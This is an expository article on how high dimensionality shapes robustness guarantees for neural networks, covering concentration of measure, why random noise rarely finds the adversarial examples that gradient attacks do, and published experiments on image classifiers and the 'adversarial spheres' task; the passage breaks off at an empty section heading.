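# When high dimensionality helps and when it hurts safety guarantees for neural networks

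## Distances, angles and volumes in high-dimensional spaces

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, using many adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness values of a picture and outputs a score for each possible label. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one coordinate per number, so we can measure the distance between two images or the angle between two internal states of a model. The dimension of the space, d, is the number of coordinates.

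Three high-dimensional spaces come up in work on safety: the spaces of inputs, hidden states and weights. A classifier for color images of 32 by 32 pixels has an input space of 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel has three color values. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the input space has 150,528 dimensions. The hidden state is the vector of activations that a network passes between its layers. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 4,096 dimensions for the hidden states of the language models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The weight space of each model has about seven billion dimensions.

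A safety guarantee for a neural network is a proven statement about how its output can change when a point in a high-dimensional space moves. Many such proofs rely on a few elementary geometric facts that seem wrong to anyone used to three dimensions. Most mistakes come from applying these facts to the wrong space or in the wrong units.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

If a vector of length 1 points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical size of a coordinate, measured by its root mean square, is therefore 1/√d. The same holds for the vector's component along any direction fixed in advance, because all directions are equally likely. In a hidden-state space with d = 4,096, the typical component is 1/64, or about 0.016. This component is the cosine of the angle between the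 vector and the fixed direction, and a cosine of 1/64 corresponds to an angle of about 89.1 degrees.

Components much larger than this are extremely rare. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) shows that for large d, the probability that a given component exceeds √(ρ/d) in absolute value is at most exp(−ρ/3), and that any number above 2 can replace the 3. The proof generates a random direction by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and dividing the resulting vector by its length. A large component then requires either an unusually large Gaussian number or an unusually short vector, and both have exponentially small probability. A sharper inequality below justifies using 2 itself, which means that in 4,096 dimensions a given component of a random direction exceeds 0.1 in absolute value with probability at most 1.3 in a billion.

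A d-dimensional space therefore has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than the d exactly perpendicular ones. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) develops a version of the following counting argument. If we draw N random directions, there are about N²/2 pairs. If that number times the chance that a single pair has a cosine beyond ε is less than 1, then some draw has no such pair. N can be as large as about √2·exp(dε²/4) under this condition. For d = 4,096 and cosines of at most 0.1, that is about 39,000 directions, and doubling the dimension raises it to more than a billion.

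But this exponential growth starts only once dε² is large. In 768 dimensions, the width of many smaller language models, the same count gives 2.6 billion directions if cosines may reach 1/3, but only nine, too few to be useful, if they may reach only 0.1. Luisto searched this range numerically and found 8,000 directions with no cosine above 0.082, which is about ten times the dimension.

A second caution is that learned vectors may not point in random directions. Luisto also measured the cosines between the input vectors that language models use to represent words and word fragments. If these vectors pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, their cosines would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.036. The measured cosines average 0.27 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT. The learned vectors share a common component, and its size cannot be predicted from the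 dimension alone.

### Random noise has a predictable length

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates. The squared length of the noise vector is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so the length is close to σ√d. For a 224×224 color image, √d is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) and σ is 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale, the noise is invisible but its length is about 1.5.

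The length also varies very little from one draw to the next. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer give an upper bound of 2·exp(−dt²/8), for t below 1, on the chance that the squared length differs from its average by more than a fraction t of that average. With d = 150,528, the chance of a difference above 3 percent is less than one in ten million. Keith Ball's *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997) describes the same effect geometrically. For σ = 1, nearly all the probability lies in a shell of radius about √d and thickness about 1, whatever the dimension. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote, uses this kind of noise, so its noisy copies all lie at almost the same distance from the original.

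Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian mostly lie far from the center, even though the density is highest there, because there is much more volume farther out. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a fraction ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, so the outermost 0.1 percent of the radius contains 0.3 percent of the volume in three dimensions and 98 percent in 4,096 dimensions. Moving outward from the center of the Gaussian, the volume at each radius at first grows faster than the density falls, and samples concentrate near the radius where this reverses.

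### Converting between measures of size

Researchers studying robustness usually measure a perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, or its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change it makes to any single coordinate. In d dimensions, a perturbation that changes no coordinate by more than s has an ℓ2 norm of at most s√d, with equality when every coordinate changes by exactly s.

A common limit on changes to an image classifier's input is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Changing every coordinate by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 in a 32×32 color image and 12.2 in a 224×224 one. In the larger image, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1 can move one color value of one pixel from 0 to 1, or move all 150,528 values by 0.0026 each, about two thirds of a brightness step.

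The gap between the two norms widens with dimension because the space of images grows in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. Images with d values between 0 and 1 fill a d-dimensional cube with side 1, whose diagonal has length √d. The ℓ2 distance from an all-black to an all-white image is therefore 55 at the smaller image size and 388 at the larger, while the ℓ∞ distance is 1 at both.

Whether models become more fragile as the input dimension d grows depends on which measure of perturbation size is held fixed. At a fixed ℓ2 length, an evenly spread change is seven times smaller per coordinate in a 224×224 image than in a 32×32 one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared change per coordinate, which is the squared ℓ2 length divided by d. Holding this quantity fixed lets the ℓ2 length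 grow as √d. Two theorems can therefore appear to contradict each other about the effect of dimension only because they hold different quantities fixed.

### Concentration of measure

Take any space with a distance and a probability distribution on it. Choose a region A that holds at least half of the probability, and enlarge it by adding every point within distance t of it. Some probability may still lie outside. The concentration function α(t) is the largest share that can lie outside, over all possible choices of A:

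α(t) = sup { 1 − μ(A_t) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 },

where μ is the probability and A_t the enlarged region. If α falls quickly as t grows, almost all points lie close to every region that holds half of the probability, however strange its shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) credits the function to Amir and Milman, and the approach to earlier work in which Milman used an estimate by Paul Lévy for the size of caps on a sphere.

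The sphere is the standard example. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove that on the unit sphere in d dimensions, for d of at least 3,

α(t) ≤ ½·exp(−dt²/2),

with distance measured along the surface. The proof has two steps. Lévy's theorem establishes that, of all regions covering half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least when enlarged, so it is enough to check hemispheres. The points farther than t from a hemisphere form a cap around the opposite pole, and their component along the axis exceeds sin t. Components that large are rare, for the reason already given. Concentration on the sphere is near-perpendicularity with Lévy's theorem added, and the theorem does the surprising part of the work, because it carries the estimate from hemispheres to regions of any shape.

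With t = 0.1, an angle of 5.7 degrees, the cap covers 45 percent of a sphere in three dimensions but less than a billionth of one in 4,096 dimensions. The natural unit of distance is again 1/√d, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. More than 99 percent of the surface lies within three of these units, or 2.7 degrees, of any region that covers half of it.

An equivalent result holds for functions instead of regions. Suppose a function on the sphere never changes by more than the distance moved. By the bound of Aubrun and colleagues, it differs from its median by more than t on at most a fraction exp(−dt²/2) of the surface. Ball points out that such a function can differ by as much as 2 between opposite points and still be practically constant on most of the sphere when d is large.

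*On the geometry of similarity search* lists other families of spaces that concentrate as the sphere does, including the groups of rotations in n dimensions. But a large d does not guarantee concentration. If a distribution consists of two tight clumps with half of the probability each, and A is one of them, the other stays wholly outside the enlarged region until t reaches the gap between them, in any number of dimensions.

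Whether d appears in the bound also depends on the units of distance. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the corresponding bound is ½·exp(−t²/2), which does not depend on d. But a typical noise vector has length about √d, and dividing all distances by √d gives the sphere's formula again.

### Two kinds of guarantee

An average-case guarantee bounds how often a model fails when inputs or perturbations come from a stated distribution. Under a worst-case guarantee, no perturbation up to a given size changes the output. The certified radius is the largest size for which a method can prove this.

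Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, defines robustness as the probability that a network's predicted class stays the same when a fixed input is perturbed by length r in a random direction. Even if that probability is 0.999999999, the class still changes in some directions. Someone building an adversarial example searches for those directions rather than sampling at random.

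Some definitions combine the two kinds. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability, over randomly drawn inputs, that a damaging perturbation exists within distance ε. This averages over inputs but takes the worst case over perturbations. When reading any robustness claim, it therefore helps to identify which variables are random and which an adversary chooses.

The disagreement over whether dimension helps or hurts comes largely from what each side fixes and what it draws at random. Those who expect dimension to protect a model fix the input and draw the perturbation at random. If the harmful directions form a cap, their share of all directions shrinks exponentially with the input dimension d. Kůrková derives bounds on robustness that rise quickly with d and fall only mildly with the number of units in the network. Those who expect dimension to expose a model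 fix a region where the output is wrong, or merely different, and draw the input at random. If the region is large enough, concentration of measure implies that only an exponentially small share of inputs are far from it, so nearly every input is close to it. Both arguments use the same estimate for the size of a cap, and both can be right about the same model.

### Ambient and effective dimension

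So far d has been the ambient dimension, which is the number of coordinates. It can be much larger than the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably. In a photograph, for example, neighboring pixels mostly have similar values. Researchers call this smaller number the effective dimension, and there is more than one way to measure it.

The participation ratio of a dataset is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the data along the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. If instead 10 of 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the others have variance 1, the ratio is about 249, which does not correspond to any visible feature of the data.

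Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data set. Estimators commonly infer it from how the number of neighbors within a small radius r grows with r. Growth like r^k indicates k dimensions. Intrinsic dimension can be smaller or larger than the participation ratio. Points spread evenly around a circle have intrinsic dimension 1 and participation ratio 2, while the Gaussian cloud with those 4,096 variances has intrinsic dimension 4,096 and participation ratio 249.

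This choice affects every formula above. If a random perturbation moves a hidden state in only 100 directions, equally in each, its typical component along one of them is 1/10 rather than 1/64. If the noise spreads over all 4,096 directions but the network responds to only 100, those 100 receive about 2.4 percent (100/4,096) of the squared length. By a lemma that Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer quote, the chance that they receive at least twice that share is below one in four million.

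Concentration depends on how the data are distributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that the part of the input space occupied by a class of real images shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises. The sphere's formula therefore cannot be applied to photographs just by setting d = 150,528.

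## Why random noise misses what an attacker finds

A classifier divides its input space into regions, one for each label, and a perturbation changes the label when it moves the input across a boundary. An attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that does this. Noise moves the input in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost parallel to the boundary.

### One flat boundary

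Suppose an input lies at distance a from a flat boundary in a d-dimensional input space. The shortest adversarial perturbation points straight at the boundary and has length a. A random perturbation of length r crosses only if its component in that one direction exceeds a. This component is typically about r/√d, so noise much longer than a can still fall short. The perturbations that do cross form a cap on a sphere of radius r, and the usual estimate for the size of a cap gives

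P(crossing) ≤ exp(−a²d/2r²).

Kůrková proves the bound in this form. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a slightly sharper bound, ½(1 − a²/r²)^(d/2), for perturbations sampled uniformly from the ball of radius r.

For a 32×32 color image (d = 3,072), random noise five times as long as the shortest attack has at most a 3 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of crossing the decision boundary. In three dimensions, the chance would be 40 percent. At ten times the attack's length, the chance for the image is still at most one in ten million. When d is large, the noise's component in the attack's direction is very nearly Gaussian, so the chance of crossing is about 0.3 percent at 20 times the attack's length and 16 percent at √d ≈ 55 times.

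### Many flat pieces

The boundary of a real network has many pieces. Kůrková extends the bound to deep networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each unit switches on or off along a fold in the input space. The folds cut the space into convex cells, and within a cell the network is a linear function plus a constant. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of units n, but no cell has more than n flat faces. If the faces include the decision boundary itself, the predicted class is constant inside each cell. A perturbation can therefore change the class only by crossing one of at most n planes, and adding up their chances gives

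P(class changes) ≤ n·exp(−a²d/2r²),

where a is now the distance from the input to the nearest face of its cell.

A modest increase in the exponent offsets the factor n. In 3,072 dimensions, the bound for a network with one unit stays below one in a million for noise up to 10.5 times as long as a. With a million units, that limit falls to 7.5 times.

But this comparison keeps *a* constant, whereas adding units adds folds, many of which don't affect the label. If the distances from an input to *n* folds were spread evenly over some range, the nearest would lie at about 1/*n* of that range. With a million units, if the nearest fold is closer than about a tenth of the noise's length, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Anyone applying the theorem to a trained network would first have to measure *a*. Kůrková also notes that the proof does not apply to convolutional networks, which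 use the same weights at every position of an image.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, conjectured that such inputs are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. For ReLU networks, Kůrková's bound supports the claim that they are improbable, provided the number of units grows no faster than a polynomial in d. The claim that they are dense is false, because any input strictly inside its cell has a small ball around it on which the class never changes.

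### The √d law

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) fix a random noise direction and calculate how far the input must move along it before its label changes. If the boundary is flat and the shortest attack has length a, this distance is a divided by the component of the unit noise direction that points toward the boundary. In d dimensions that component is typically about 1/√d, so the distance is about a√d. For a 224×224 color image, which has 150,528 dimensions, random noise typically has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest attack to change the label.

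The same paper also considers an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The part of the attack direction that lies inside the subspace has a relative length of about √(m/d), so the shortest successful perturbation there has length about a√(d/m). The paper's theorem guarantees that, with high probability, this length is within about 15 percent of a√(d/m) when m is at least 250. For the 224×224 image, searching ten random dimensions reduces the factor from 388 to 123, and searching 1 percent of the dimensions reduces it to 10. A perturbation that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous if an attacker optimizes the small remaining part.

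Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with image perturbations made only by combining randomly shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These perturbations span a subspace with 1/228 as many dimensions as the input. The best one was invisible in the picture but still caused a misclassification.

Curvature complicates the law because random noise moves the input mostly parallel to the boundary. To bring the input closer to the boundary by a distance a, the noise typically has to move it about a√d parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about a²d/2R, which is small compared with a only if R is much larger than ad/2. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for curved boundaries has a condition of the same form, requiring R to be at least 5ad/m times a constant that approaches 1 when m is large. They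 define R as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where it bends most sharply.

They tested the law on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the input's dimensions. Two were small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10's small color photographs. The other two were larger networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The length needed to change the label averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times a√(d/m). The agreement is very good, but none of the tests came close to purely random noise. The smallest subspace for the ImageNet networks had about 1,500 dimensions, and the law requires a boundary at least 1,500 times flatter for a single random direction.

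### Two thousand random perturbations per image

Sutton and colleagues tested purely random noise on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Fashion MNIST (28×28 grayscale pictures of clothing), and a German traffic sign benchmark (30×30 color pictures). For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. For the other datasets, they trained small convolutional networks, each to tell two classes apart.

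To attack each correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's loss (its measure of error) rises fastest. They then tried 256 equally spaced steps in that direction, up to a length of 5, and recorded the shortest one that changed the label. If the attack succeeded, they applied 2,000 random perturbations to the image, drawn from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that shortest step. Because the space has so many dimensions, nearly all of these perturbations were almost as long as the radius. An image counts as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label.

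The table gives their results on test images, in percent. The last three columns are percentages of the attackable images. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

| Dataset | Input dimension | Accuracy | Attackable | Flipped, noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
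| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 99.4 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5 | 97.1 | – | – | 1.4 |

On ImageNet, random noise up to five times the length of the attack caused virtually no misclassifications, but Sutton and colleagues give no detailed figures. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that could be attacked ranged from 70 to almost 100 percent across all 45 pairs of classes.

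The gap is large on every dataset and widest for the images with the most dimensions, as the theory predicts. The comparison across datasets is only suggestive, though, because the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in design, training and number of classes.

The flat-boundary formula, however, predicts far fewer flips than the experiments found. For noise five times as long as the attack, it bounds the chance that one sample flips a CIFAR-10 image at 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Even 2,000 samples should almost never flip an image, but they flipped 2.6 percent of images. At ten times the attack's length, the bound allows at most 0.02 percent of images to flip, but 41 percent did. For ResNet50, the bound is about 10⁻³²⁹ per sample, but 2.5 percent of images flipped.

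### Why the flat-boundary prediction is too extreme

The formula assumes that a is the true distance to the boundary. The recorded attack gives only an upper bound on this distance, because Sutton and colleagues searched along a single direction. If the boundary is flat and closer than about 3.3r/√d, 2,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions will probably include a flip. This threshold is 0.3 times the attack's length when the noise is five times as long as the attack, and 0.6 times when the noise is ten times as long. Flat boundaries would therefore reproduce the CIFAR-10 figures if the true distance was below 0.6 times the recorded length for 41 percent of the attackable images and below 0.3 times for 2.6 percent.

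One of their examples fits this reading. For a picture of a cat, the attack found a perturbation of length 1.94 that changed the label, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 also changed it. A flat boundary at distance 0.61 would produce the same rate for random perturbations. An attack that searches along one direction could plausibly overshoot that distance by a factor of three, but only a stronger attack on the same images would confirm that this happened.

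For 2.5 percent of the attackable images on ResNet50, the true distance to the boundary would have to be less than 9 percent of the recorded attack length. The spacing of the trial steps may explain some of these cases, because no recorded attack can be shorter than about 0.02, even when the image is much closer to the boundary.

Curvature can have the same effect. Suppose the boundary is a large sphere enclosing the input, with a radius 50 times the distance a from the input to the nearest point on the sphere. Over the distance a that an attacker moves, the boundary is nearly flat. But noise of length 10a moves the input sideways by almost 10a, and over that distance the sphere curves inward by about a, so roughly half of all random perturbations cross it. A boundary that curves the other way would make noise even less effective than the formula predicts. The measurements do not separate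 the effect of curvature from that of overlong attacks, and both probably contribute.

A third explanation, that images or networks have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates, does not account for the cat's flip rate if the boundary is flat. Sutton and colleagues spread their noise evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, so its component toward a flat boundary is r/√3,072 however few directions the network uses. If the recorded attack were the shortest, the flat-boundary formula would give the cat's flip rate in about 300 dimensions, but this number only restates the rate. Effective dimension matters when the noise itself varies in only a few directions, because its component toward the boundary is then larger if those directions span the attack direction. Blur or a change of lighting may be closer to this case than independent noise in every pixel, so a model that passes a test with pixel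 noise can still fail under ordinary disturbances of the same length.

### Training on noise

If noise rarely reaches the boundary, training on noisy images should do little to move it. Sutton and colleagues retrained their networks for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding fresh noise to each image every time the network processed it. With the strongest noise, uniform between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, median test accuracy fell from 96 to 84 percent, while the median share of attackable images rose from 90 to 97 percent. Weak noise, between −0.1 and 0.1, lowered accuracy by only about one point, but the median attackable share still rose to 95 percent, and in all nine pairs the average successful attack changed the image less than before.

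The geometry explains most of this. Training on noisy copies of an image pushes the boundary away only where some of the copies cross it. The strongest noise has a length of about 32, but its typical component in any one direction is only 0.58. It can push the boundary about that far from each image, perhaps two or three times as far, and longer attacks still succeed. After this training, the average attack on test images had a length between 0.64 and 1.41, depending on the pair of classes. Pushing the boundary farther takes more noise in every coordinate, but 0.58 per coordinate already overwhelms images whose values run from 0 to 1.

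The average length of attacks grew as the training noise got stronger. Sutton and colleagues warn that this may partly be an artifact, because a less accurate network misclassifies more of the images near its boundary, and misclassified images are left out of the attack test.

### When random tests do work

Noise can reveal a vulnerability if typical inputs lie close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two simple models. In the first, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the classifier's boundary is a plane midway between the centers, ε from each. If ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely. When the dimension d is high, however, a random point in either ball is only about 1/√d from that ball's center, measured along the line through both centers. Nearly all points therefore lie on the correct side of the plane, at a distance close to ε.

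High accuracy, robustness to noise and vulnerability to attack then occur together. For ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, the bounds of Sutton and colleagues imply that the classifier mislabels at most two points in a million. All but two in a million have an adversarial perturbation of length 0.1 or less, but random noise of that length causes a wrong label at most about three times in 100,000. A perturbation that pushes one point 0.1 beyond the plane also pushes almost every other point of the same class across. Sutton and colleagues extend these results to arbitrary data distributions and to boundaries that ripple around a plane, although the bounds then depend on how far typical data lie from the plane and how strong the ripples are.

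In the second model, each class fills half a ball, and the two flat faces are parallel, each at distance ε from the boundary between them. With ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, random noise of length 0.1 changes a label with probability below 10⁻⁶²⁵. If the faces touch, so that ε = 0, a typical point lies about 1/√d from the boundary, and noise of length r has a component of about r/√d toward it. Because both shrink at the same rate as d grows, the chance of a changed label stays above a positive constant, as Sutton and colleagues prove. For large d, this chance is about arctan(r)/π, which is 3 percent for r = 0.1 and 25 percent for r = 1, so testing a hundred noisy inputs would almost certainly reveal the problem.

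The touching half-balls are more fragile, since some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A margin of ε makes the classifier safer because no perturbation shorter than ε can change a label. But once ε is several times r/√d, the margin also makes random tests miss longer attacks. For d = 10,000 and r = 0.1, that threshold is a few thousandths.

### Networks with random weights

None of this explains why the boundary lies so close to typical inputs. There is a proof for networks with random weights, which networks usually have before training. The simplest case is a linear function f(x) = w·x, with w in a random direction, that assigns one class to positive values and another to negative ones. The distance from x to the boundary is the component of x along w, which is about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. An attack of that length flips the sign, while random noise must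 be about as long as the input itself to do so, by the √d law.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that many nonlinear networks behave in nearly the same way. For smooth units and an input scaled to length √d, their argument rests on three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output f(x) is at most a constant, independent of d.
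2. The gradient of f with respect to the input has at least some constant length.
3. Over a distance R, the gradient changes by at most about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

By the third estimate, f is almost linear out to distances that are large but well below √d. Together with the first two estimates, this implies that a step of constant length along the gradient, in whichever direction moves the output toward zero, is enough to change its sign. Since the input has length about √d, the relative perturbation is about 1/√d. ReLU networks need a separate argument because their gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, but the conclusion is the same.

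*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, for networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues removed that restriction for two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) then covered any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another.

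The constants in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues grow exponentially with the number of layers. Their paper also shows that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its output hardly ever changes.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to convolutional networks, using concentration of measure on the group of rotations. The proof shows that an adversarial perturbation exists but gives no method for finding it. In this theorem, d is the number of values at each position of the input, not the number of coordinates in the whole input. A color image has three values per pixel, and for d = 3 the guaranteed perturbation has a larger norm than the image. The theorem is therefore useful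 only for inputs with many values per position.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They scaled the images to length 28, the square root of their dimension d, so a relative perturbation of 1/√d has length 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. That distance has the predicted order of magnitude, but an experiment with only one input dimension cannot test how the distance changes with d.

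### What a clean noise test establishes

Suppose a tester applies N independent random perturbations to an input, and none changes the label. If each perturbation had probability p of changing the label, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN) for small p. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, so the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that p is below that limit. The limit is 0.15 percent after 2,000 tests with no label change, and three in a million after a million.

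This calculation does not depend on the dimension or on any assumption about the network or its boundary. It gives an average-case guarantee for one input and one distribution of noise. If the tester draws a new input for every test, the guarantee covers the failure rate over both inputs and noise. Such a guarantee may be what an engineer needs for a camera with a noisy sensor, provided that the test noise resembles the sensor's.

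The test is much less informative about an attacker's chances. A failure rate below 0.15 percent means that a flat boundary lies at least 3r/√d away. With noise of length r = 5 in d = 3,072 dimensions, 2,000 clean tests rule out a flat boundary closer than 0.27. A million clean tests raise this distance only to 0.41, and a billion to 0.52, because it grows with the square root of ln N. Finding a flat boundary at distance 1 would take more than 10²⁷ random samples, but an attacker can get the right direction immediately from the gradient. Sutton and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that use noise to certify robustness.

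Unless we assume the decision boundary is flat, finding no errors in N noisy samples does not rule out even the closest attacks. A thin spike of misclassified points could reach almost to the input and still occupy less than 3/N of the noise distribution.

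## How a small error region can lie close to almost every input

The bounds on random noise start from one input at a known distance from the decision boundary. A second kind of argument starts from the error region, the set of all inputs on which a model is wrong. It requires no assumptions about the network or the region's shape. If the data spread widely enough over a high-dimensional input space, even an error region with a tiny probability is close to almost every input.

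### Enlarging the error region twice

Concentration of measure concerns regions that hold at least half of the probability, while a good classifier's error region may hold only 0.1 percent. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) extend the argument to these small regions by enlarging the error region in two steps. Let μ be the error rate, the probability that an input falls in the error region. As before, α(t) is the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than t from a region holding at least half of it.

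1. Enlarge the error region by a distance t₁ for which α(t₁) is less than μ. The enlarged region must hold more than half of the probability. Otherwise the inputs outside it would hold at least half, and every error would lie farther than t₁ from them. At most α(t₁) of the probability can lie that far away, but the errors hold μ, which is more.
2. Enlarge the result by a further distance t₂. Because it already held more than half of the probability, at most α(t₂) remains outside.

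Therefore, at most a fraction α(t₂) of inputs lie farther than t₁ + t₂ from an error. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in 500 dimensions and the error rate is 0.1 percent. The sphere's concentration bound then gives t₁ ≈ 0.16 and, to cover 99 percent of inputs, t₂ ≈ 0.13, so at least 99 percent of inputs lie within about 0.29 of an error.

On the sphere, the isoperimetric inequality gives a slightly better answer in a single step. Of all regions with a given probability, a cap gains the least when enlarged, so errors are farthest from typical inputs when they all sit in one cap. A random input's component along the cap's axis is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. A cap of probability μ therefore begins at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d above the equator, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability μ. Half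 of all inputs lie on the cap's side of the equator, so the median distance to an error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) derives a bound of this form for the average distance, which is almost the same. For an error rate of 0.1 percent in 500 dimensions, the bound is 3.09/22.4, or about 0.14, while two random points on the same sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

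The table gives the median distance, measured along the surface of the unit sphere, when all errors form one cap. No other arrangement of the errors gives a larger median distance.

| Error rate | d = 3 | d = 500 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.37 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.51 | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| One in a million | 1.57 | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| One in a billion | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0.015 |

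Making the model more accurate raises this limit very slowly. To double it from 0.14 to 0.28 in 500 dimensions, the error rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in three billion.

### Two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested the argument on a task that meets its assumptions exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn with equal probability from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same center. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from.

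"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. The network classified all 20 million correctly. The search for errors started at random points and repeatedly moved in the direction that increased the network's loss, returning to the sphere after every step, so any error it found was a possible input with a known correct label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

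The theorem could not have predicted these errors because it requires a positive error rate, and a sample without errors gives only an upper limit on that rate, here about three in ten million for the inner sphere. Even at that rate, the theorem would allow an average distance of 0.22 to the nearest error, but the network's errors were closer to typical inputs than that.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space show why the errors went unnoticed. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary was almost a perfect circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice met the outer sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, though it may have missed some.

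A simpler network shows how a model can be almost always right even when many of its coefficients are wrong. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. In suitable coordinates, it assigns a point x to the inner sphere when Σaᵢxᵢ² is less than 1. It makes no errors if all 500 coefficients aᵢ lie between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, this network also classified 20 million random points correctly, but 325 of its coefficients were outside this range.

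The mistakes in the coefficients cancel because each xᵢ² averages 1/500 for a random point on the inner sphere, which makes the sum close to the average coefficient. If half of the coefficients were 0.5 and the other half 1.1, all 500 would be wrong. The sum would still average 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and would exceed 1 with probability below 10⁻³³. An attacker can enlarge the coordinates with coefficient 1.1 and shrink the others, which produces an error at a distance of about 0.37 from a typical point.

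The ellipsoid network learned a perfect boundary when trained on 50 million points instead of one million, but the ordinary ReLU network did not with the same amount of data. Gilmer and colleagues also started the ellipsoid network with correct coefficients and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

They also trained 60 networks of three designs on samples of different sizes and measured them during training, while errors were still frequent enough to count. The average distance to an error was always close to the maximum that the theorem allows. Rearranging these networks' errors could therefore have increased the distance very little, and any larger increase would have required fewer errors.

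### Other distributions with errors

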